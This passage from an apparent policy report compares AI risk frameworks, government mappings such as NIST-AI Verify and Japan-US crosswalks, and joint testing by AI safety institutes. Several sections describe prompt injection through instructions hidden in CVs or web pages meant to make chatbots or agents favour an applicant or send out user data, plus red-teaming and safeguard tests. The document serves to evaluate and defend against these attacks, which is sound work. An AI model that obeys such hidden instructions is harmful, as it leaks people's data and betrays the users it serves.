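The OECD is more confident that work done under other frameworks counts towards its own. It says that companies that meaningfully implement other AI risk frameworks can meet many of the expectations in its guide, and that compliance with national rules will often count towards the related parts. The OECD can say this because the guide is its own voluntary standard, but it has no authority to decide that following the guide satisfies Article 9 of the AI Act or any provision of Korean law. It goes a little further in its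 promotional article, where it presents the tables as a way for companies to understand how the guide can help them meet expectations from several sources. This is accurate as long as readers don't take "help" to mean that following the guide is enough.

An OECD standard can still have practical force if whoever controls access to a market adopts it. The OECD's *Steering AI's Future* gives the example of gold. The London Bullion Market Association, exchanges in Istanbul and India, and a commodities centre in Dubai all require companies to prove that they follow OECD standards on responsible business before they can trade it. The OECD thinks AI governance could converge in a similar way.

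The comparison with the gold trade is encouraging but imperfect. A few institutions could impose the same condition on much of the gold market, whereas a company can sell an AI hiring tool directly to employers without going through an exchange. The guide identifies some possible "control points", such as chip makers and developers of foundation models (large models on which other companies build products), because they deal with so many other firms. Investors are another possibility. Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced in 2023 that it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to demonstrate risk management and due diligence in line with OECD standards. These arrangements could spread one set of practices widely, but regulators would still have to decide whether to accept the results.

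### Where the terms part

The guide's glossary explains much of the OECD's caution, although some terms pose little difficulty. The EU, NIST, the Council of Europe and the ASEAN guide on AI all use the OECD's definition of an AI system or something close to it, and the OECD considers the concepts of monitoring and tracking equivalent across frameworks.

The definitions of "risk" are harder to reconcile. In the OECD's business guidelines, it means the likelihood of harm to people, the environment or society, which the OECD calls an outward-facing approach. The AI Act also concerns harm to others, but specifically to public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on objectives and, like NIST's framework, includes both good and bad effects. Under ISO 31000, the Singaporean firm could list both the loss of a major client and the chance to win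 a new market as risks. Neither would belong in an OECD due diligence file unless it also harmed someone outside the firm.

The difference affects how a company responds to a risk. NIST notes that an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. If the firm buys insurance against discrimination claims, it transfers part of its financial risk. The program is still just as likely to reject qualified women, so in the OECD's sense the firm has not reduced the risk to them. The OECD describes the actions under NIST's Manage function as generally consistent with its due diligence recommendations. That is fair for most of them, but a company that mainly transfers or accepts risks may do little of what Step 3 recommends.

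The frameworks also differ over whose conduct a company should examine, which the OECD calls the key difference in how they use terms related to due diligence. The OECD's own guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles explicitly cover harm through business relationships, while the other frameworks focus on an organisation's own operations, products and services. NIST's Govern function does include a category on third-party software, data and supply chains, but the OECD guidelines cover more. Under them, the firm would have to ask how its data supplier treats the people who label CVs, and whether an employer that wants to buy the program has a history of discrimination.

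Even an ordinary word like "deploy" can differ in meaning between frameworks. Under the OECD's AI Principles, a company deploys a system by making it available for use, while the EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The Singaporean firm therefore deploys its program in the OECD's sense when it puts the program on sale, but under the AI Act the deployer is the employer that uses it to screen applicants. If the firm copied the word from one file to the other, it could assign a legal duty to the wrong company.

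The OECD generally resolves these differences by adopting the widest meaning. For example, it treats "assess" as covering trustworthiness, a company's involvement in harm and risks to the company itself. This works well for a guide that has to accommodate many frameworks, but the narrower meanings still differ, so a company that moves from one framework to another has to check what the terms mean in each.

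### OECD Watch's objections

Some of the sharpest criticism of the guide came from OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it said that the final text fell short of expectations after two years of advocacy with trade unions and others. It welcomed the six-step approach, the attention to companies throughout the AI industry and the emphasis on consulting affected people, but identified three gaps.

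Its main objection is that the OECD did not list and illustrate the wide range of harm that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. The OECD deliberately left this out, describing the guide as "risk-agnostic" so that it will stay relevant as understanding of AI changes, and it leaves each company to identify its own priorities. The guide does include some examples, such as a list of high-risk uses and the cases of the surveillance software and the image labellers.

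The OECD's reasoning would justify keeping a list of harms open-ended, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the list short, since a fuller one could go in an annex or on a website, which are easier to change than the guide itself. A fuller list could help companies new to the subject know what to look for, and would make it easier to compare what different frameworks cover. The OECD plans to publish online models that apply the guide to specific risks and users. These would meet much of this objection if they concentrated on the leading risks and types of company, as OECD Watch wants.

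OECD Watch also says that the OECD failed to draw attention to repressive governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. The guide does tell companies to consider whether police forces or intelligence agencies will use a system, and it lists predictive policing and asylum decisions among potentially high-risk uses. Where domestic law conflicts with international standards, it advises companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI to repress peaceful protest, and to consider staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights. But these passages are spread across a long document, which does not treat sales to repressive governments as a separate subject.

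The last objection bears most directly on interoperability. OECD Watch says the OECD implied gaps in other AI laws and standards, particularly on remedy and on consulting affected people, but did not spell them out. The OECD acknowledges that other frameworks treat both subjects less comprehensively, but does not name them. Naming them would have meant criticising its own members' laws and standards in a document that all members had to support.

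The tables supply some of the missing detail. Those for Steps 1 and 2 have 18 rows each, while the table for Step 6, on remedy, has seven and omits the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Korea's AI Basic Act. A company that had followed all four would find nothing in the table to show which of its existing work it could reuse for Step 6.

A framework missing from the Step 6 table may still have a provision on remedy. The Council of Europe's method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights is also absent from that table, but the OECD cites that method's section on "Access to Remedies" under Step 3. A company reading only the Step 6 table cannot tell whether a framework lacks a provision or the OECD has placed it somewhere else.

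## What do the mappings made by pairs of governments contain?

Singapore and Japan have each worked with the United States on mappings, one of which is far more detailed than the OECD's tables. The two Singapore-US documents list paired provision numbers with almost no commentary, while the two Japan-US documents also describe differences. None of the four commits a government to accept work done under the other's framework. Parts of them are already out of date because of revisions on all sides.

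### The Singapore-US announcement

Singapore and the United States held their first Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies in Washington in October 2023. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) then announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) that the two countries "have made their AI Governance frameworks interoperable". The announcement was based on a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's framework, the first that either government had completed with another government.

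The ministry expected the mapping to clarify how companies could meet the requirements of both frameworks and to reduce their compliance costs, but it did not estimate the saving. Both frameworks are voluntary, so "requirements" is a strong word. No regulator agreed to accept work done under either framework. Before October 2023, customers and investors were already free to treat work under one framework as good enough for the other.

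In the dialogue, the governments also planned to set up an AI Governance Group to exchange information, and to increase technical work on testing, validation and certification. Both plans could in principle have gone further. For example, an agreement on certification could save a company an audit. The ministers also held a roundtable with 13 companies.

### How the governments built the rows

The first mapping, which NIST (2023) dates 12 October, lists the 19 categories of NIST's framework in one column and the related items in AI Verify in another. Many rows are very broad. The governments paired Govern 4, which concerns a culture that considers and communicates AI risk, with everything in AI Verify's fairness section and with items on transparency, safety and accountability. The row for Measure 2, on evaluating whether systems are trustworthy, cites all 11 of AI Verify's principles, so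 a company looking for a specific document would learn little from it.

FPF attributes the overlaps to the frameworks' different purposes. NIST's categories describe how an organisation should manage risk, whereas AI Verify's items are checks on a system and the practices behind it. A NIST category may therefore need several checks, some of which may also be useful under other categories. For example, AI Verify's check on AI policy, Accountability 9.1.1, appeared under both Govern 4 and Govern 5.

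The second mapping, from May 2025, is much more detailed. It covers the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion document from July 2024 in which NIST suggests actions against risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Each action has a code, such as MS-2.7-007 for the seventh suggested action under subcategory 2.7 of Measure. AI Verify numbers its processes in a similar way, so Safety 4.1.1 is the first process for reaching the first outcome under principle 4. For every process, AI Verify lists the evidence a company should hold, and the company marks the process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and adds an explanation if necessary.

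Each row in the second mapping lists one NIST action and the AI Verify process or processes that NIST (2025) and IMDA consider related to it. Of the 212 actions, 160 have one related process and the other 52 have two to four. The mapping comes close to the control-level one that Syed Ahmed of Infosys requested in Geneva.

The mapping is complete in only one direction, so the full left column can mislead. The 212 actions map to only 58 AI Verify processes. None maps to reproducibility, one of AI Verify's 11 principles, which has 12 processes on matters such as recording which data and code produced each version of a model. Only one action maps to human agency and oversight. A company that started with a full NIST file and followed every row could still have an empty reproducibility section in its Singaporean file, and it would have to read AI Verify itself to find the gap.

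Another possible reason why the mapping matches every NIST action is that parts of Singapore's updated AI Verify framework closely follow NIST's wording. For example, NIST suggests using visualisations to help non-technical people understand a generative model, and IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives nearly the same advice in its first process on transparency. Safety 4.1.1 also includes NIST's suggestion to document the instructions given to red-teamers. Singapore released the updated version on 29 May 2025, the same month as the mapping, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page.

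Singapore appears to have written some of NIST's suggestions into its own framework, and the mapping appears to record where they are. This makes the mapping more useful to companies than a comparison of two unrelated texts, because the same work satisfies the shared passages in both frameworks. But as with the OECD's four steps, the borrowing makes the number of matches weak evidence of independent agreement.

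### One row in detail

The row for MS-2.7-007 shows how much a match can leave out. Both sides call for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

| | NIST action MS-2.7-007 | AI Verify process Safety 4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evaluate security and resilience | Test regularly for safety and possible harms |
| Problems named | Help with attacks on other systems, such as malicious code or phishing; prompt injection; attacks on the model, such as data poisoning and model extraction | Hallucination, toxic output |
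| Method | Red-teaming | Benchmarks and red-teaming, at several points before and after release |
| Evidence | None specified for the action; the subcategory calls for documented evaluation | Documented results from a tool such as Project Moonshot |
| Who judges the result | Not specified | People the company chooses, such as the system's owner, product manager or risk team |

Suppose the Singaporean firm with the CV-screening program adds a chatbot that reads CVs and answers questions from applicants and recruiters. To complete Safety 4.1.1, the firm uses Project Moonshot, a testing tool for generative AI, to send the chatbot prompts designed to provoke insults and false statements. The firm's red-teamers also try to provoke them by hand. The product manager and the risk team decide the scores are acceptable, and the firm files the results and marks the process "Yes".

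An American customer then asks for evidence on MS-2.7-007. The firm's file shows that it carries out red-teaming and keeps records. But an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV that tells the chatbot to recommend that applicant or reveal details about the others. NIST names this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in its action, but IMDA does not name it in Safety 4.1.1. If the firm's red-teamers tested only for insults and false statements, the file contains no evidence about this attack. The firm would have to run additional tests, though it could use the same staff and test environment.

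In the other direction, an American company with a good report on prompt injection and data poisoning would have done red-teaming of the kind MS-2.7-007 describes. To complete Safety 4.1.1, it would still need results on toxic output and hallucination, benchmark scores, and a decision on whether the scores were acceptable.

The pairing is still defensible, because AI Verify lets companies choose benchmarks that suit their product, and Safety 4.1.1 mentions finding vulnerabilities as well as risks. If the firm had chosen to test for prompt injection, much of its report would have served both purposes. Whether the evidence serves both depends on what the firm tested, which readers can't tell from the pair of numbers.

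The row also omits AI Verify's separate section on security. NIST and IMDA link several neighbouring actions to Security 5.2.1, under which companies model the threats to their systems, but they link MS-2.7-007 only to Safety 4.1.1. They also link eight other NIST actions to Safety 4.1.1, including one on red-teaming for leaks of personal data and one on benchmarks for bias and hateful content. NIST treats attacks, privacy leaks and bias as subjects for separate tests, but a company could base a "Yes" for Safety 4.1.1 in AI Verify on any one of them.

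### Nineteen actions and one check

The most extreme case is Accountability 9.10.1, on seeking feedback from people outside the development team. Nineteen of the 212 actions map to it, more than twice as many as map to Safety 4.1.1. The evidence for this check in AI Verify is documents showing that the company engaged with the relevant people before and after release, received feedback and used it. Five of the 19 actions illustrate how varied they are.

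| Action | What NIST suggests | What a "Yes" for 9.10.1 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MP-1.2-002 | Verify that test data and participants represent the system's users | How closely they match the users |
| MP-3.4-004 | Distinguish tests of people's proficiency from tests of the AI's capabilities | Whether the company kept them apart |
| MS-1.3-003 | Verify that those running feedback exercises do not also develop the model | Whether they were independent, since AI Verify asks for this only "where applicable" |
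| MS-2.8-004 | Test whether users can follow the instructions | Whether the feedback concerned instructions at all |
| MS-4.2-005 | Record how feedback affected decisions to release or retire the system | Which decisions it affected |

Most of these points appear somewhere in Accountability 9.10.1, so a company that follows it closely would address many of them. But a company's answer can mislead others who rely on it. A company that held one focus group before release and another afterwards, and changed a few menu labels as a result, might reasonably mark the process "Yes". An American customer who used the mapping to convert that answer into NIST's terms would then see 19 apparent matches, all based on those two focus groups.

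The conversion also drops NIST's advice in MP-3.4-004 that companies distinguish tests of how well people work with a system from tests of what the system can do. AI Verify mentions both kinds of test, but only as examples in the same list of possible feedback exercises.

The conversion is safer in the other direction. A company that had carried out all 19 of NIST's actions and kept the records would almost certainly have enough evidence for Accountability 9.10.1. When a mapping matches many detailed provisions to a few general ones, evidence for the detailed provisions is therefore more likely to satisfy the general ones than the reverse. Neither Singapore-US document includes a warning about this.

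### Technical tests without a counterpart

In 2023, NIST and IMDA mapped AI Verify's process checks, but not its software tests, to NIST's framework. FPF explains that the framework has no technical testing toolkit to map those tests to.

This left out some of the most useful evidence. Anyone with the same model, data and software can repeat a numerical test, whereas a written policy has to fit the organisation that adopted it. FPF notes that companies can still use the test results under NIST's framework. For instance, AI Verify's explainability test measures how much each input contributes to a decision, and NIST suggests feature importance as one way to explain a system. For the CV-screening program, the test could show how much weight the program gives to years of experience compared with the name of a university. The firm could put that result in its American file, but it would have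 to work out where it belongs without help from the mapping.

The 2025 mapping partly closes this gap, since Safety 4.1.1 is a technical test for generative AI. One of the suggested actions paired with it is to use a purpose-built test environment, such as NIST's own software, Dioptra. The governments therefore matched a suggestion to use Dioptra with a process for which Singapore suggests Project Moonshot. They did not address whether the two tools would give the same system similar scores, which joint testing could show but a comparison of texts could not.

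NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, might eventually provide more to map to. It sets out a general approach to testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October. The approach would not correspond exactly to AI Verify, which is software that runs particular tests, but it could give AI Verify's results a clearer place in American documentation.

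### Japan and the United States record differences

Japan and the United States took a different approach in 2024. They compared the frameworks' terms in one document and then their concepts in another, and they left room in both to describe how the frameworks differ.

The first document, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, compares NIST's definitions with those in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Some are close, such as those of robustness, which both sides describe as maintaining performance in a variety of conditions. The document also records where one side has no definition. Japan's guidelines did not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and did not clearly mention resilience. NIST did not define four terms that matter in the Japanese text: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

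Because the document prints the full definitions side by side, a reader can immediately see differences it does not comment on, such as how each side defines accuracy. NIST defines it as how close a result comes to the true value or one accepted as true. Under the Japanese guidelines, an AI system is accurate if it works satisfactorily for the requirements. Suppose the CV-screening program agrees with expert recruiters about 80% of the time, and a Japanese employer needs only a rough first sort. The employer could call the program accurate in its Japanese file, but in its American file it would have to report how far the program's results differed from the experts' judgements. The Singapore-US mappings give only the numbers of the AI Verify items, so a reader has to look up each one.

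The second document, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, covers 39 topics. It describes a difference for six of them:

- **Adversarial attacks:** both sides treat these as a risk, but NIST also recommends red-teaming.
- **Deployment:** both want regular monitoring after release, and Japan also suggests incentives for reporting problems.
- **Decommissioning:** NIST wants procedures for shutting a system down safely, while Japan focuses on what to tell people after a service ends.
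- **Diversity:** both want a diverse range of people to take part, and NIST adds expertise from several disciplines.
- **Drift**, or change in a system's performance over time: both recognise the risk, and NIST adds regular monitoring to detect it.
- **Pre-trained models:** NIST lists a wide range of concerns, including privacy and bias, while Japan goes further on security.

Companies can use these notes to see what work remains, and the Singapore-US mappings contain nothing equivalent. For example, a firm with a Japanese file on decommissioning may have a good notice to customers but no shutdown procedure, and it would learn from the note to look for one.

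For the other 33 topics, the entry is "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means the comparison found no major conceptual difference, though differences may still exist. The caution is necessary because some of these entries fit poorly with the first document. The second document notes no difference on explainability, interpretability or privacy, though Japan did not define any of these terms. It also notes no difference on fairness, though NIST divides bias into three categories (systemic, statistical and human) and Japan does not categorize it.

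The two findings can both be correct if the second document's standard is only that both sides treat a topic in broadly the same spirit. That is a low standard for a company that wants to reuse its work. For risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept, the table cites seven NIST subcategories and one passage in a Japanese appendix. The company can infer from "No differences noted" that both governments want it to think about the subject, but not that a document written for the Japanese passage would cover all seven subcategories.

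The choice of topics also affected the result. The 39 topics came from NIST's Playbook, a collection of suggestions for using its framework, and Japan identified the passages in its guidelines that addressed them. The topics do not include fair competition or innovation, which the first document had listed as Japanese terms missing from NIST's framework. As with Singapore's reproducibility checks, the comparison tends to leave out material that the American text does not cover.

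### How the mappings have aged

A mapping compares two texts as they stood when it was made, and either government can change its own text without the other's agreement. In all four mappings, at least one of the texts has since changed or is under revision.

| Mapping | Texts compared | Changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore-US, October 2023 | NIST AI RMF 1.0 and AI Verify as it stood in 2023 | New version of AI Verify in May 2025; NIST is revising its framework |
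| Singapore-US, May 2025 | NIST's Generative AI Profile and the updated AI Verify | NIST is revising the framework on which the profile builds |
| Japan-US, 2024 (both documents) | NIST AI RMF 1.0 and Japan's guidelines | Further versions of Japan's guidelines, most recently in March 2026; NIST is revising its framework |

The Singapore-US mapping of 2023 is the most out of date, because Singapore has since renumbered the *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Six rows of the mapping cite Transparency 1.2.4, which no longer exists. Others cite Reproducibility 3.13 or 3.14, but that section now ends at 3.12. The mapping also cites six items from a twelfth heading, on organisational considerations, but the current framework has only 11 headings.

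Some of the old numbers still exist but now seem to refer to something else, which is harder to notice than a missing number. The 2023 mapping links Govern 1, on risk management policies, to Safety 4.1.1. That number now refers to the red-teaming process for generative AI, which AI Verify was not designed to cover in 2023. A company that used the old mapping with the new framework would find a process under that number and might not notice that it was the wrong one. The mapping gives little warning of this, because it states which version of NIST's framework it covers but not which version of AI Verify.

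The 2025 mapping covers the Generative AI Profile, not the 19 categories of the main framework, so it does not replace the earlier mapping. The Singaporean firm can use the 2025 mapping for its chatbot. The earlier mapping, which has the broken references, is more relevant to the firm's original CV-screening program because that program is a conventional predictive model.

Japan has revised its guidelines three times since April 2024, in November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026 (Hamamoto, 2026). In *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines*, Hamamoto, who works for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, compares the latest two versions and finds that most of the changes clarify the meaning of terms. The ten common guiding principles did not change, so the part of the terminology mapping that follows those principles probably remains usable.

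Version 1.2 adds definitions of AI agents, physical AI, training and inference, none of which has an entry in the 2024 terminology document. It also no longer classes discriminatory output as a purely technical risk, because it also involves ethical and legal questions. This brings Japan somewhat closer to NIST, which already treated bias as partly a matter of institutions and human judgement. Revisions can therefore make frameworks more or less alike, and in either case the old mapping is no longer accurate.

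Japan's communications and economy ministries call their *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (MIC and METI, 2026) a "living document" and plan to keep updating it. The document also mentions a separate set of voluntary guidelines, which the government adopted in December 2025 under a new AI law. It advises companies that work across borders to obey local laws, which still apply where a mapping exists.

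On the American side, the changes ordered in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would affect the mappings unevenly. The subjects NIST has to remove include diversity, equity and inclusion, which appears in the title of Govern 3. The 2023 mapping links Govern 3 to items under eight of AI Verify's principles. Diversity is also one of the 39 topics in the Japan-US comparison. If NIST removes or rewrites these provisions, Singapore's and Japan's provisions will stay in force as guidance but lose their American counterparts. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies from March, reports that the subcategory on fairness and bias was still in place and the framework's core structure was stable.

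NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, which would need its own mapping. The basic vocabulary is changing too. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) used "Super Intelligence (SI)" where it would previously have written "artificial intelligence". The bulletin announced a draft guide to attacks on machine learning and the defences against them, focused on systems that act as agents. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. The draft covers the same subject as MS-2.7-007, so that action's list of attacks may soon be out of date.

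None of the four mappings sets a date for review or makes anyone responsible for corrections. That would matter less if the officials who wrote them still met regularly, but it is unclear whether they do. The May 2025 mapping shows that NIST and IMDA continued to work together after the US administration changed that January. It is uncertain whether the Singapore-US dialogue or its planned AI Governance Group is active in 2026, or whether Japan and the United States intend to update their two documents. Until someone updates the mappings, a company that uses any of them should check each reference against the current text on both sides, which reduces the time the mapping saves.

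## Can one country's AI safety tests be relied on in another?

AI safety institutes have tested models together since 2024, but their international network does not require members to accept each other's results. The joint tests give good reasons for caution. In the first, three institutes gave the same model the same reading test and got scores up to 9.4 points apart. Later exercises had problems with translation, national law and automated grading.

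### Four things to trust

A test result describes how one system behaved under conditions that an outsider mostly cannot see, whereas a mapping compares published documents. Suppose an institute in Singapore tests the chatbot that the Singaporean firm added to its CV-screening program, and finds that it resisted 95% of the instructions hidden in CVs. An EU authority that wanted to rely on this figure would have to trust four things.

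| What the authority must trust | What it would need to know | How the 95% could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Which attacks the testers tried, how often, and how they decided whether an attack had worked | An automated grader missed some of the successful attacks |
| The version | Which model, instructions and filters the tested chatbot used | The firm switched to another model before selling the chatbot in Europe |
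| The threshold | What rate of resistance is good enough for hiring | Singapore accepts one failure in 20 and the EU does not |
| The tester | How skilled and independent the testers were, and what access they had | A better team would have found attacks that work more often |

Good records can remove much of the doubt about the method and the version, but the threshold is a policy choice that records cannot settle. Two authorities may agree that the chatbot fails one time in 20 but disagree about whether employers should use it. The EU authority could still accept Singapore's measurement and apply its own threshold.

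### What the institutes have agreed

The US and UK AI safety institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. They planned to align their methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. In November the EU's AI Office and Singapore's institute signed an administrative arrangement covering information exchange and joint testing. Governments normally use such documents for cooperation that creates no legal duties, so a binding promise to accept the other side's test results would be unusual in either.

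AI safety institutes have tested models together. The US and UK institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024 (Hersey, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, 2024). Korea and Singapore later tested whether AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could do ordinary work without leaking sensitive data. In January 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the end of that exercise in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*. Joint testing largely avoids the question of reliance, because each institute takes part in the work instead of having to trust another's finished report.

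The wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its *Mission statement*, the members "plan" and "intend" to work together on research and testing, in line with their own mandates. A member could ignore another's test result without breaking these statements of intention.

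In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026. The network published a list of agreed principles and open questions in February and its first guide to testing methods in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will next work on more guidance, especially for testing agents.

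### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one in November 2026 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
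| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability | Singapore, with some runs by Australia and Japan; UK for hacking |
| Agents, July 2025 | Four unnamed models as agents | Data leakage and fraud in nine languages; hacking ability | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

All three were studies of method, and none produced a verdict that a regulator could adopt. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which describes the language exercise, warns against treating the results as a sign that any system is safe or appropriate for release. The full report on that exercise also anonymizes the models' safety scores, so an authority that wanted to use them could not match a score to a system and would fail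 the second condition in the table above.

### The pilot: same model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the three institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US, although Singapore and the US used the same eight examples.

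The institutes then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's mathematics score rose by more than six points, to 96.2%.

The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model will invent an answer. For this test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

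| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |

All of these scores are valid. The American team spent extra time improving its prompts, so its score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score shows what the model does with little help. But if a law set a pass mark of 80, the model would pass in the US and fail in the other two countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* suggests reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies, which would at least show foreign readers how much the choice of prompt mattered.

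Only the US institute ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the prompts gave worked examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may explain some of the gap.

The pilot is encouraging in one respect, because the institutes could explain their differences once they had shared everything. But they worked under favourable conditions, with public model weights, harmless test questions and weekly meetings between experts from the three institutes. An authority that receives only a score from abroad has none of these advantages.

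### Ten languages, and several kinds of law

For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to test a model's safeguards. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people from each institute checked its grades in the languages they knew.

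On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, with results for every language within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six languages, including 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Errors at that rate could hide a gap as large as the one the institutes were trying to measure, or create a false one, so the institutes used the human grades in the reported scores.

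The automated and human graders disagreed most often because the automated grader accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated grader passed the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader failed it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

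National law caused a different problem. One of the prompts that checked whether a model would help users infringe copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, considered the prompt invalid under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. A response that fails the test in one country may therefore be harmless in another. More careful measurement would not remove this difference, because it comes from the countries' laws.

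Translation could also change what a prompt tested. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds more innocent. Some languages had only one human grader. The Telugu grader noted that their own judgement could be biased and that nobody had independently checked it.

In a separate part of the exercise, the UK tested Mistral Large's hacking ability on two benchmarks, one of them from France. This time the members agreed on prompts before they started. The network reported that this saved time it might otherwise have spent reconciling results, as it had in the pilot.

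### Agents are harder to grade

The agent exercise gave two models 156 tasks per language and simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send away the user's data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%.

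An outsider could easily misread these figures because an agent failed if it either carried out a harmful instruction or refused a harmless task. The pass rate therefore combines safety and usefulness, and an authority concerned only with safety would need the results for each type of task. Seah and colleagues recommend looking at each type separately.

Two other models served as graders, and they were less reliable than the one in the language exercise, though the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a Kenyan authority would have less reason to trust an automated result in Kiswahili than a French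 authority would to trust one in French.

People also disagreed. The institutes debated, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders insisted on a pass or fail for doubtful cases, while others were more likely to mark them impossible to assess.

In the hacking part of the exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia examined how much test settings affect results. They ran two models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, normally with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including rewording the prompt and removing individual tools, made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, since both models did much worse on one set of puzzles than on the other.

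Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was an exception. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39%. The other model was much less sensitive, possibly because it had additional limits on its choice of words. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature without having tested under equivalent conditions.

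Even when the settings stayed the same, the result of a single attempt was unreliable. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 57% of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and for the other model the figure was 49%. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A simple check for anyone receiving foreign results is to ask how many times the testers ran each task.

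Faults in the test environment could make a model look less capable than it was. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Errors like this are dangerous in a test of hacking ability because a government that relied on the low score might conclude that the model posed less risk than it did.

### Common methods

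*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide published by the NAAIMES network in July 2026, addresses many of these problems. It separates how testers obtain answers from how they score them. When testers compare models, they should always score answers the same way. They may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

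The guide also tells testers to:

- keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from those that produce the final score
- check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample
- record the model version, the company that hosts it, the version of the test code and all relevant settings
- keep full logs of what the model received and produced

If the three institutes had followed this advice in the pilot, their reading scores could still have differed, but a foreign reader could have seen why. The guide is therefore a step towards tests that others can rely on. But it leaves out agents, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so it would not cover the test of hidden instructions in CVs or help anyone decide whether 95% is good enough.

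Members also disagree, or remain unsure, about how much a test report should contain. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded in February 2026 that they could not settle how flexible a common report template should be, though they agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat a test. Canada's institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as test questions about biological weapons and successful methods of defeating safeguards. These exceptions are sensible, since publication could help attackers and let developers train models on the questions. But unless the institutes share the material confidentially, foreign authorities will find it hardest to repeat the tests that matter most for security.

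### Who is competent to test?

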